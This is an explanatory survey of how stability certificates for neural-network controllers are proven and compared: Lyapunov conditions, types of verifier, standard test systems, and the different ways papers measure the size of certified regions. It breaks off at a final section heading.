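# Numerical Benchmarks for Certified Stability of Neural-Network Controllers

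## What a stability certificate for a neural-network controller proves

A neural-network controller is a trained function that reads the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs the force or torque to apply. A stability certificate for such a controller is a mathematical proof that the system returns to a target state from every starting point in a stated region, including those that nobody has tested. Researchers have developed several kinds of proof method, which they compare on a shared set of small test systems, mostly by the size of the region each method certifies and the computing time it needs.

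### States, closed loops and regions of attraction

The state x is the list of numbers that determines how the system moves next. A pendulum's state has two numbers, and the state of a drone flying in three dimensions has twelve. In discrete time, the uncontrolled system, or plant, moves from x to f(x, u), where u is the control input. When the controller π sets u = π(x), the plant and controller together form the closed loop, which moves from x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). In continuous time, the closed loop is a differential equation, dx/dt = g(x). An equilibrium is a state the closed loop never leaves once it is there. By convention, the target equilibrium is at the origin, x = 0.

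The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to that equilibrium. For most nonlinear systems, nobody can write this set down because the equations of motion can't be solved. A proof method therefore gives a certified region, a set proven to lie inside the region of attraction. Conservatism is the part of the region of attraction that the certified region leaves out.

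### The Lyapunov conditions

The standard way round the unsolvable equations is to watch one number instead of the whole state. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces the idea with a damped pendulum: friction drains its energy whenever it moves, so the pendulum must end up at rest, whatever path it takes. A Lyapunov function V plays the part of energy for systems that have no convenient physical energy. It has to satisfy two conditions:

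- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V falls along every trajectory. In discrete time this means V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0. In continuous time it means ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V and the product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves that the discrete-time conditions make the origin asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. Many papers impose the slightly stronger condition that V shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, which also gives a rate of convergence.

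A sublevel set of V, the set of states where V(x) ≤ ρ for some chosen ρ, turns "close enough" into a specific region. If V falls along trajectories everywhere in a bounded sublevel set except at the origin, a trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, which makes the set forward invariant. Since V keeps falling, the trajectory also converges to the origin, so the whole sublevel set lies inside the region of attraction.

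Tedrake gives a one-dimensional example with the closed loop dx/dt = −x + x³. The plant dx/dt = x + x³ + u with the controller u = −2x produces this closed loop, and a network of two neurons can represent that controller. The candidate Lyapunov function V = x²/2 has the rate of change x(−x + x³) = −x²(1 − x²), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1. The largest sublevel set that can be certified with this V is therefore V < 1/2, which is the interval −1 < x < 1. This is the origin's entire region of attraction, because 1 and −1 are equilibria and trajectories that start beyond them diverge to infinity.

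Usually a method checks the conditions only inside a bounded domain, most often a box. A successful check over the whole box does not certify the whole box, because a trajectory can leave it, and this matters for every later comparison. Consider the discrete-time system that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₂), with V = x₁² + 4x₂² and the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. V falls at every state in the box other than the origin, yet the corner (1, 1) moves to (1.5, 0.5), which is outside the box, where the method has not checked the conditions. The cautious choice is to certify only the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box. Here that set is V ≤ 1, an ellipse that covers 39% of the box.

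*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one widely used verifier, gives a less restrictive criterion. It allows the sublevel set to extend beyond the box and keeps only the part inside, provided that every state in that part moves to a state in the box. The next state also has a lower V, so it remains in that part of the set. In the example, with the same controller, Lyapunov function and box, this allows any ρ up to 2 and enlarges the certified region to 64% of the box. In continuous time, the corresponding requirement is that the motion never points out of the box where the set meets the boundary.

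### Why sampled states are not a proof

Both conditions apply to every state in a continuous region, but a computer can evaluate only finitely many. Suppose an engineer tests the one-dimensional example at 1,000 random states between −1.001 and 1.001. The decrease condition fails near the two ends of this interval, and a trajectory starting at 1.0005, for example, diverges. These failing regions make up only about 0.1% of the interval, so the test has about a 37% chance of missing them entirely.

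*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) ranks three checks by strength: a formal proof, a gradient-based search for violating states, and simulation from random starts. In every run on cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), networks that had gone through only the first stage of training passed the simulation check but failed the other two. Their sampled trajectories converged, but the learned V was not a valid Lyapunov function over the set it was meant to cover.

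Samples can prove a condition across a whole region if one also knows how fast the tested quantity can vary between them. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) does this with a grid. At each grid point, V must fall by more than Lτ, where τ measures how far a state can lie from the nearest grid point and L bounds how steeply the change in V varies. In the one-dimensional example, L is about 0.54 between −0.8 and 0.8, and a grid with a spacing of 0.002 needs about 800 points to cover that interval. A six-dimensional system with the same spacing and range in each dimension would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ points.

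Even in one dimension, that grid fails for |x| below about 0.023, because the decrease shrinks to zero at the origin and falls below the margin. Most numerical methods have a similar problem and exclude a small region around the equilibrium. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) excludes a box extending 10⁻⁶ from the origin in each coordinate, and reports that this is two to four orders of magnitude smaller than the regions competing verifiers exclude. In the two-stage study, Li and colleagues instead exclude a small inner sublevel set and prove that every trajectory from the larger set enters it in finite time and stays there. This proves that trajectories get close to the equilibrium, but not that they converge to it. Bof and colleagues show that a stable linear approximation at the origin guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood, but this completes the convergence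 proof only if that neighbourhood is also proven to contain the excluded region.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a condition and a domain and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false condition. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the condition or finds a counterexample, a state where the condition fails. A sound but incomplete verifier can still be useful, since its only errors are returning "unknown" or reporting a true condition as violated. These errors lead to conservatism, meaning that the certified region is smaller than necessary.

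Authors define soundness and completeness differently. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, require that a complete solver never return "unknown", and treat finishing in finitely many steps as a separate property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts finishing in finite time as part of completeness, and giving only genuine counterexamples as part of soundness. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, the first paper on that tool, use completeness to mean only that a falsified condition is really false, so a program that always returned "unknown" would be complete if the definition were taken literally.

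The label also needs checking against the implementation. That first paper presents its algorithm as sound and complete, but it tests the decrease condition with a sampling-based optimiser, which is guaranteed to find the worst state only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the later paper and replace the test with certified bounds.

Two further qualifications apply to tools that are sound in theory. First, for nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers, the procedure in Gao, Avigad and Clarke's *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) decides only approximately whether a formula has a solution. Given a formula and a small tolerance δ, it reports either that the formula has no solution or that a version loosened by δ has one. When the formula describes a violation of the Lyapunov conditions, "no solution"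 proves that the conditions hold, but the other answer may be a false alarm. Second, a proof about real-number arithmetic may not hold for the network that runs in floating point, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the heuristics inside sophisticated solvers can also break soundness.

### Three tasks that look alike

Papers with similar titles may solve quite different problems. In the narrowest problem, the verifier receives a trained controller and a candidate V and must decide whether the conditions hold. The applications in the α,β-CROWN tutorial are of this kind.

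A harder task is to find V for a controller that is already fixed. Richards and colleagues do this by representing V as a neural network whose sublevel sets can adapt to the shape of the region of attraction. They point out that the sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, so they cannot fill a region of any other shape, however good the verifier is. Because the controller is fixed, the true region of attraction does not change, so a larger certified region always means less conservatism.

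Training the controller and V together removes that fixed reference. Li and colleagues say their two-stage method aims to maximise the volume of the certified set over both networks at once. A larger certified region may then come from a tighter proof or from a controller that stabilises more states, and we cannot tell which from the volume alone.

The most common way to train for a certificate is counterexample-guided training, which serves both the second and third tasks. A learner fits the networks on sampled states, then a verifier or a less computationally intensive search looks for states that violate the conditions. The learner adds those states to its data, and the cycle repeats until no more are found. If the search was not done by a sound verifier, one still has to confirm the result. Yarbrough and colleagues illustrate one round on a two-variable polynomial system that is stable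 but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Their eight-neuron candidate divided the domain into 16 pieces, and the verifier found violations in ten of them, each of which supplied a new training point.

The method is known to be much better at refining a nearly working pair of networks than at creating one. In the tutorial, Li and colleagues describe an alternative called certified training, which optimises the verifier's own bounds. On a planar quadrotor (a drone confined to a vertical plane), networks trained this way were five times faster to verify than networks trained on counterexamples.

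### The families of proof method

Six families account for most of the published comparisons. Several exploit the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which makes a network piecewise linear.

- Quadratic constraints replace each activation function by a quadratic inequality that all its input-output pairs satisfy. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, then searches for V.
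- Sum-of-squares programming looks for a polynomial V and proves the conditions by writing polynomials as sums of squares. In its basic form it needs polynomial dynamics.
- SMT solvers, chiefly dReal, search for a state that violates the conditions, and a proof that no such state exists is the certificate.
- Mixed-integer programming encodes the on-or-off status of each ReLU neuron as a whole-number variable and optimises for the worst violation.
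- Bound propagation with branch and bound pushes linear upper and lower bounds through the whole expression, and splits the domain wherever the bounds are too loose to decide. α,β-CROWN does this on a graphics processor for tens of thousands of pieces at a time.
- Enumeration of linear regions lists the polyhedral pieces on which a ReLU network is linear and checks the conditions on each piece separately.

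Claims that some of these methods are slow tend to come from people with a competing tool. The α,β-CROWN tutorial says that SMT, mixed-integer and semidefinite methods scale poorly, and both Hyperlyve papers say much the same about the exhaustive branch and bound in α,β-CROWN.

### Certified size and computing time

Comparisons between these methods depend on the size of the certified region and the computing time. Either is easy to improve by making the other worse. In the one-dimensional example, a method that stopped at |x| ≤ 0.01 would have an easier condition to check but would certify only 1% of the region of attraction. If a paper reports a large region without a computing time, readers can't tell whether the computation took minutes or weeks, or whether the method would finish on a system with one more dimension.

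The volume and the verification time also have to belong to the same claim. Li and colleagues report them in separate tables for their two-stage method. For the planar quadrotor, the average volume is 6.6 million and the verification time is 209,504 seconds, or about 58 hours. That time went into proving that trajectories cannot leave the set where V ≤ 0.2. The volume is supported only by a gradient-based search that found no counterexample, according to a note in the table.

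## The dynamical systems used as tests

Researchers test stability certificates on about a dozen standard systems, most of them textbook problems from control engineering. Li and colleagues use nine in their two-stage study, from a two-state oscillator to a twelve-state drone. The number of states is the usual guide to difficulty, but only a rough one, because systems with the same number of states can pose different problems, and papers often change a system's parameters while keeping its name.

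The table lists the recurring systems, their input limits, and the largest box in which any of the studies below trained or checked a certificate. The half-widths of each box are listed with positions and angles (in radians) first, then their rates of change.

| System | States | Input limits | Half-widths of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | ±1 | 6, 8.5 |
| Double integrator | 2 | ±1 | 27.6, 9.6 |
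| Inverted pendulum | 2 | several, from ±mgl/3 to ±8.15 mgl | 30, 120 |
| Path tracking | 2 | ±l/v or ±1.68 l/v | 12, 12 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | ±30 | 4.8, 3.6, 13.2, 13.2 |
| Two-link arm | 4 | two torques, no stated limit | π/8 in every state |
| Vehicle lateral dynamics | 4 | steering angle ±π/6 | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | two rotors, 0 to 1.25 mg each | 12, 13.2, 12, 19.2, 20.4, 88.8 |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | two thrusters, 0 to mg each | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, 6, 8.4, 33.6 |
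| Ducted fan | 6 | −10 to 10 sideways, 0 to 10 upward | 6, 7.2, 10.8, 4.8, 3.6, 25.2 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | two rotors | 0.1, 0.2π, 0.2, 0.2π for the state; 0.05, 0.1π, 0.1, 0.1π for the estimation error |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | four rotors, 0 to 3.6 each | – |

### Two states

The Van der Pol oscillator follows dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + (1 − x₁²)x₂ + u. The term (1 − x₁²)x₂ speeds up the motion when x₁ lies between −1 and 1, and slows it like friction outside that range. Without control, the state therefore spirals away from the origin and settles on a closed loop around it. The controller has to overcome this outward motion with an input of at most 1.

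The double integrator models a cart on a frictionless track, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. The plant is linear, so the only nonlinearities are the input limit and the network. A bounded force can bring the cart to rest at the origin from any starting state, given enough time and room, so a small certified region must be due to the controller or the proof method.

In path tracking, a vehicle moving at speed v follows a curved path. Its two states are the distance d from the path and the heading error θ, with

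dd/dt = v sin θ and dθ/dt = (v/l)u − cos θ / (r/v − sin θ).

Under the two input limits in the table, steering can turn the vehicle at no more than 1 or 1.68 radians per second. This system adds a target that needs a non-zero input, because the vehicle has to keep steering at u = l/r to stay on the path. If the network output zero at the target, the vehicle would drive straight off the curve. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by construction, subtracting the network's own output at the target, adding the input that the target requires, and then clipping the result to the input limits.

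### Several problems called "inverted pendulum"

The inverted pendulum appears in nearly every paper. A motor has to bring a rod with a weight at its end to the upright position and keep it there. With primes for derivatives in time, the equation is

θ″ = (g/l) sin θ − (β/ml²) θ′ + u/(ml²),

where θ is the angle from upright, m the mass, l the length of the rod, β the friction coefficient, g the acceleration due to gravity and u the motor's torque. Gravity pulls the rod away from upright with a torque of mgl sin θ, which peaks at mgl when the rod is horizontal. The ratio of the torque limit to mgl therefore largely decides how hard the problem is.

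*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses a pendulum with a 0.15 kg mass, a 0.5 m rod and a motor torque limit of 0.7 N·m. The maximum gravitational torque, mgl, is 0.736 N·m, slightly more than the motor can supply. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) keeps the mass, rod and friction but raises the limit to 1 N·m, so the motor can overcome gravity at every angle.

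Papers that learn a Lyapunov function along with the controller usually state the torque limit as a multiple of mgl. Li and colleagues use 8.15 mgl for their "large torque" case and 1.02 mgl for "small torque". *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two limits when the controller receives the full state. For output feedback, where the controller receives only the angle, it uses 1.36 mgl and mgl/3. On the 0.15 kg pendulum, the first three multiples come to almost exactly 6, 0.75 and 1 N·m, which suggests that these papers all started from the same mass and rod length.

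| Limit as a multiple of mgl | Limit for 0.15 kg and 0.5 m | Largest lean from upright at which the motor can always hold the rod |
|---|---|---|
| 8.15 | 6 N·m | no restriction |
| 1.36 | 1 N·m | no restriction |
| 1.02 | 0.75 N·m | no restriction |
| 0.95 | 0.7 N·m | 72° |
| 0.33 | 0.25 N·m | 19.5° |

If the torque limit is above mgl, the motor can lift the rod directly from any angle. At 1.02 mgl the margin at the horizontal is 2%, so the controller must apply almost full torque in the right direction as the rod passes through the horizontal. Below mgl, there is a range of angles around the horizontal where the motor can't overcome gravity. A rod that hangs straight down can then get up only by swinging back and forth until it has enough momentum to pass through that range. The controller must therefore push the rod away from upright part of the time. Because the Lyapunov function must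 fall even then, it can't be a simple measure of distance from upright.

Friction can rule out even this. Yin and colleagues give their pendulum a friction coefficient of 0.5 N·m·s/rad, which is high for such a light rod. Starting from rest, motor and gravity together can't push it faster than about 2.9 radians per second, and it would need more than 8 to coast through the range where gravity's torque exceeds the motor's. No controller can swing this pendulum up from hanging, so the hanging position is outside the true region of attraction. A torque limit of mgl/3 is even more restrictive near the upright position, where a rod at rest that leans by more than 19.5° falls further at first whatever the motor does.

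Yarbrough and colleagues use another pendulum, with a 5 kg mass, a 5 m rod, very little friction and no stated torque limit. It falls from upright about three times as slowly as a pendulum with a 0.5 m rod.

The boxes differ even more than the pendulums. Newton and Papachristodoulou search for a Lyapunov function within 0.3 radians of upright and 1.4 radians per second. In their large-torque case, Li and colleagues' final box extends to 30 radians, nearly five full turns in each direction, and 120 radians per second. Its area is about 8,600 times as large. In the equations, an upright rod that has made a full turn is in a different state from one that has not, so a controller has to unwind the turns to reach the target. A plot of a certified region can therefore extend well beyond the single turn that covers every physical position of the pendulum.

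### Four states

The cart-pole has one input, a horizontal force on the cart, which must control both the cart and the pole. To move the cart right while keeping the pole up, the controller first has to push left so that the pole leans right. Li and colleagues use a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole of length 1 m and a force limit of 30 N, nearly three times the combined weight, so the difficulty comes from the coupling between cart and pole rather than from limited force. Their final region of attraction fills less than 1% of the training box, so random sampling is a poor way to train because almost all the points fall outside the region.

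The two-link arm of Yarbrough and colleagues has a motor at each of its two joints. The links are 1 m long with masses of 0.8 and 2.3 kg, and the goal is to hold the arm out horizontally, which takes constant torques of about 53 and 23 N·m. Each joint's motion affects the other, and the equations contain the inverse of a matrix that changes with the angle of the second joint. The arm's controller is the largest of any stability test described here.

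Yin and colleagues' second example is a car keeping its lane at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The states are its distance from the lane edge, its heading relative to the road, and the rates at which both change. The car has a mass of 1,670 kg, and the controller steers the front wheels by up to π/6 (30°). The equations are linear apart from the network and the steering limit, which suits methods based on quadratic constraints. The steering that reaches the wheels may also deviate from the command through any stable linear system with a gain of up to 0.1. The stability proof has to hold for every such deviation, whereas most certificates cover one exact model.

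### Six states

The planar quadrotor has two rotors. With thrusts u₁ and u₂ and tilt θ, its equations are

x″ = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ / m, y″ = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ / m − g, θ″ = l(u₁ − u₂)/I.

Both rotors push along the craft's own axis, so it has to tilt before it can move sideways, and tilting reduces its lift. Li and colleagues use a mass of 0.486 kg, an arm length of 0.25 m and a moment of inertia of 0.00383 kg·m². Each rotor can produce a thrust of up to 1.25 times the craft's weight, which is two and a half times what it needs to hover.

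The PVTOL (planar vertical take-off and landing) aircraft is nearly the same machine. It is heavier, at 4 kg, and each of its two thrusters can support its full weight. The main difference is that its velocities are expressed along the aircraft's own axes, which adds products of speed and rotation rate to the equations. Because the two systems are so similar, good results on both are weaker evidence that a method works on varied systems than good results on two unrelated ones would be.

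The ducted fan has two inputs. One is a thrust along the body, and the other is a sideways force applied away from the centre of mass, so it both pushes and turns the fan. The model also includes air drag. Li and colleagues set gravity to 0.28 m/s² instead of 9.81 m/s², so the 11.2 kg fan weighs about 3 N, while its upward thrust can reach 10 N.

The choice of box alone can decide a comparison on these systems. Yang and colleagues check their planar quadrotor in a box with half-widths of 0.75, 0.75, π/2, 4, 4 and 3, which has a volume of about 2,700. Li and colleagues start with a box 0.4 times as wide in every dimension and let it grow during training. At intervals they simulate trajectories from their current estimate of the region of attraction, stretch the box to include the furthest states that converging trajectories reach, and then enlarge it slightly. They report a volume of 6.6 million,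 about 2,400 times that of Yang and colleagues' whole box, so no method confined to that box could have matched it.

### Eight and twelve states

The eight-state system is a planar quadrotor that can't observe its own state directly. Yang and colleagues give it a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, with six rays and a range of 5 m. The quadrotor must cruise at a constant height of 1 m, so its horizontal position is irrelevant and only four of its states matter: height, tilt and their rates of change.

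A second network, the observer, estimates these states. At each step it predicts the next state from the model, then corrects that prediction using the difference between the actual and predicted lidar readings. The observer is built so that the correction is zero when the estimate is exactly right. The controller acts on an estimate that may be wrong, so the certificate has to show both that the state reaches the target and that the estimation error vanishes. This adds four error states to the four physical ones. Yang and colleagues treat the angle-only pendulum the same way, which makes it a four-state problem.

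The readings depend on the state through y/cos(θ − φ), limited to between 0 and 5, where φ is the angle of the ray. Yang and colleagues note that sum-of-squares methods can't handle this function because it is not a polynomial. The box is small, with the height within 0.1 m of the target and the tilt within 36°.

The 3D quadrotor has twelve states: three position coordinates, three angles and the rates of change of all six. Li and colleagues' version again has a mass of 0.486 kg, and each of its four rotors can deliver about three times its hovering thrust. The system is awkward because of its number of dimensions and because its rotation equations contain tan θ and 1/cos θ, where θ is the pitch angle. Both terms grow without bound as the nose approaches vertical.

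Dai and colleagues also test a twelve-state quadrotor. Their mixed-integer solver requires piecewise-linear equations, so they fit a neural network to simulations of each system and prove stability for that network. The certificate does not carry over to the equations the network approximates. The mean squared error of the fit is around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and planar quadrotor. It is around 10⁻⁴ for the 3D quadrotor, because a closer fit would require a network too large for the solver.

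### Systems that need no neural controller

Some tests have no neural controller. They measure how well a method finds and checks a Lyapunov function, but not how well it handles a network in the loop. Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) use several, including the polynomial system with no polynomial Lyapunov function and the Lorenz system, which has three states and two product terms. They set the Lorenz parameter ρ to 1/2, where every trajectory converges to the origin, instead of the 28 used in the well-known chaotic case.

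The epidemic model of Yarbrough and colleagues has between 3 and 10 states, which makes it useful for testing how computing time grows with dimension. Each state is the infected share of one node in a random network, and infected nodes can recover and catch the disease again. The target is zero infection at every node. Since a share can't be negative, this target lies at a corner of the domain. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues can't handle such a domain, so Yarbrough and colleagues leave it out of this test.

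A system can also be too easy to be a good test of the neural network it contains. Newton and Papachristodoulou test their method on a Duffing oscillator, a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with a controller that has two ReLU layers of two neurons each. They point out that this system is globally stable without a controller, so they add a three-state polynomial system that is unstable without one, and search for a certificate in a cube with sides of length 6.

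The two-state systems are still in use. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses the inverted pendulum and path tracking to compare several existing network architectures for the Lyapunov function.

### The networks and how researchers train them

The controllers are tiny by modern machine-learning standards. Yin and colleagues use two tanh layers of 32 neurons for both the pendulum and the car, or about 1,100 weights for the pendulum. Newton and Papachristodoulou's pendulum controller has five tanh layers of five neurons. Yang and colleagues use leaky-ReLU layers of 8 neurons, with four layers for the full-state pendulum and path tracking, three for the angle-only pendulum, and two for the quadrotors. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, where ReLU outputs zero. Their six-state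 quadrotor controller has about 150 weights and biases. The two-link arm's controller is much larger, with four tanh layers of 64 neurons and about 13,000 weights and biases.

How a controller is trained matters as much as its size. Yin and colleagues train theirs by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. During training, the controller samples its control input at random around the network's output, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful inputs more likely. After training, they remove the randomness and use the network's output directly. They also fix all biases at zero so that the origin is an equilibrium, but otherwise do nothing to prepare the network for a stability proof.

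Another way to obtain a neural-network controller is to train it to imitate an existing controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train a ReLU network to copy a linear quadratic regulator, the optimal linear controller for a linearised version of the system. They then train the Lyapunov function for that controller before training the two together, because joint training from random weights often fails to converge. A network can also imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every time step. Newton and Papachristodoulou cite a procedure by Fabiani and Goulart for building networks that keep the desirable properties of such a controller. Newton and Papachristodoulou take their own pendulum network from earlier work by Pauli and colleagues, and they do not say how it was trained.

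Most of the remaining systems have controllers that were trained jointly with a Lyapunov function, and so with a proof in mind from the start. Yang and colleagues, for instance, penalise large weights so that the networks' outputs change less steeply, which makes verification easier. A verifier that is fast on such a network may do much worse on one of the same size trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The two-link arm is a partial exception, because Yarbrough and colleagues used a controller trained by the method of Sun, Jha and Fan, which makes neighbouring trajectories converge. That method is also meant to give a stability guarantee, but not through the Lyapunov function that Yarbrough and colleagues later looked for.

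### What the tests leave out

The six-ray lidar is the richest sensor in the set. Yang and colleagues name images and point clouds as future work. That is a large step because their certificate requires a formula that gives the sensor reading for every state, which is simple for the distance to flat ground but not for a camera image.

No system in the set makes or breaks contact with its surroundings, as a walking robot does with every step. Dai and colleagues expect their method to extend to contact, since piecewise-linear models of contact fit readily into a mixed-integer program, but they do not test this. They also say the method would fail on systems like the unicycle, which can't slide sideways, because no controller that varies smoothly with the state can bring such a system to rest at a chosen position and heading.

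Large networks are also missing from these tests. Yarbrough and colleagues list the linear regions of a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, finding about 6.4 million in under 16 minutes, but that test includes no dynamical system and no proof of stability.

Finally, the certificates all apply to mathematical models, not physical machines. Most assume the model is exact, and Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only in the initial conditions, which leaves out sensor noise and gusts of wind. Besides the steering error in Yin and colleagues' car, the main exception is a version of the pendulum in which Newton and Papachristodoulou let the rod's length range from 0.2 to 0.8 m. To find a certificate for it, they shrink the box to 0.1 radians and 0.3 radians per second.

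## How the size of a certified region is measured

Researchers usually report the size of a region certified on one of these systems as a single number. They use several different measures of size, which can rank the same two regions in opposite order.

### Ellipsoids and inscribed shapes

If the Lyapunov function is quadratic, the certified region is an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 for some matrix P. A larger P means a smaller ellipsoid, so designers minimise some measure of P's size. One option is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is easy to minimise in a semidefinite program because it is linear in P. Another is the log-determinant. Minimising it is the same as maximising the ellipsoid's volume, which in n dimensions is a constant divided by √det P.

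The matrix P = diag(1, 1) gives a circle of radius 1, and P = diag(0.25, 2) gives an ellipse with half-axes of 2 and 0.71.

| Measure | Circle | Ellipse | Which counts as larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of P (smaller is better) | 2 | 2.25 | circle |
| Log-determinant of P (smaller is better) | 0 | −0.69 | ellipse |
| Trace of the inverse of P | 2 | 4.5 | ellipse |
| Radius of the largest inscribed circle | 1 | 0.71 | circle |
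| Half-width of the largest inscribed square | 0.71 | 0.67 | circle |
| Area | 3.14 | 4.44 | ellipse |

The circle has the smaller trace even though the ellipse has 41% more area. When an ellipsoid's axes line up with the coordinate axes, the largest cube that fits inside it has a half-width of 1/√(trace of P). Minimising the trace therefore enlarges this cube, whose size depends mostly on the ellipsoid's narrowest direction.

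Some papers write the ellipsoid with the inverse matrix instead. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) uses xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ 1, so a larger S means a larger ellipsoid. The trace of S is the sum of the squared half-axes and depends mostly on the longest one. An ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.01 has a trace of about 100, fifty times that of a unit circle, but only a tenth of the area.

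The trace and the inscribed circle also depend on the choice of units. If the second coordinate is expressed in units half as large, all its values double. The trace of P becomes 1.25 for the circle (now an ellipse) and 0.75 for the original ellipse, and the inscribed radii become 1 and 1.41, so both rankings reverse. Both areas double, so their ratio stays the same. This invariance is a strong reason to prefer volume for systems whose states mix metres, radians and radians per second.

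The radius of an inscribed ball is the largest displacement from which recovery is guaranteed in every direction. It can also be used to measure regions that are not ellipsoids. In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024) use an inscribed cube to enlarge the region during training. They look for the smallest l such that V(x) is at most l times the largest absolute coordinate of x throughout the set V ≤ r. Every state on the boundary, where V = r, then has a coordinate of absolute value at least r/l, so a cube of half-width r/l fits inside. Adjusting the network's weights to reduce l makes the cube grow. On the cart-pole, the final regions are longer in some directions, and the cube doesn't capture that extra length. Wang and colleagues plan to try zonotopes, which are polytopes that can extend further in some directions than in others.

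### Volume from samples

Neural Lyapunov functions have no matrix P, so most papers that train them estimate the certified region's volume by sampling. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the volume of the box by the proportion of its grid points that lie in the certified region. Li and colleagues do much the same with a dense sample of points instead of a grid.

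The proportion has to be multiplied by the size of the box because it depends on the box as much as on the region. For the pendulum with large torque, the region of Shi and colleagues has an area of 505 and fills 88% of their box. The average region of Li and colleagues fills about 20% of the largest box they list for this system, but its area is 2,947, nearly six times that of Shi and colleagues' region.

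Sampling becomes unreliable when the region fills very little of the box. In the eight-state quadrotor problem, the box has a volume of about 0.001. Shi and colleagues report a certified volume of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ for their own method and 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ for an earlier one. The smaller region fills about seven millionths of the box, so about seven of a million random points would fall inside it, and the volume estimate would have a standard error of almost 40%.

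Papers also differ in how they average over several training runs. Ledesma Martin and Pauli count a failed run as a region of size zero. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, an earlier method succeeded on the cart-pole in only one run out of five. Its volume is reported as 0.93 with no spread, so the figure appears to describe only the successful run.

### Why ratios grow with dimension

Doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 4 in two dimensions, 64 in six and 4,096 in twelve. Volume ratios can be compared across dimensions by taking the n-th root, where n is the number of states. The result is the factor by which the smaller region must grow along every axis to match the larger one's volume. The table applies this to ratios from two studies of whole training methods. The last row comes from Shi and colleagues, and the others come from Li and colleagues.

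| System | States | Volume ratio | Factor per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 330 | 4.3 |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | 380 | 2.7 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 150,000 | 7.3 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 164 | 1.9 |

The 164-fold gain in eight dimensions is a smaller improvement per axis than the sixfold gain on the pendulum. The 150,000-fold gain is a factor of 7.3 per axis, which is still large but much less striking.

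The n-th root is an average, so it doesn't show which axes have grown. In the lidar problem, four of the eight axes are errors in the estimated state, so the region could gain volume by including worse initial estimates without including any more physical starting states.

### Slices and level values

Papers show regions in more than three dimensions as slices or projections. A slice fixes the states that aren't plotted, usually at their target values, while a projection shows every combination of the plotted states that occurs anywhere in the region. The two can look quite different. For example, the region x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1 extends to 1 along the x₁ axis in a slice at x₂ = 0, but its projection onto that axis extends to 2.29. Shi and colleagues show three views of the region for their eight-state system, which has 28 coordinate planes.

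A plotted region can also be larger than the certified one. Wang and colleagues let the set V ≤ r grow past the edge of the domain during training, then shrink it to the largest sublevel set inside the domain. For their pendulum, this reduces the level from 3.0 to 2.3. They plot both sets for the pendulum, but for a three-state system they omit the smaller set to keep the figure readable, so the figure shows only the larger set, which extends beyond the domain.

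The level ρ in V ≤ ρ can be used to compare the sizes of two regions only when V is the same function, because multiplying both V and ρ by ten leaves the region unchanged. Shi and colleagues fix ρ at 1 for every system, yet the volumes of their regions range from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 505. In the examples that Li and colleagues list, the pendulum's level is 0.98 under both torque limits, although the average area is 2.5 times as large with the higher limit.

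### A verified box and the invariant set inside it

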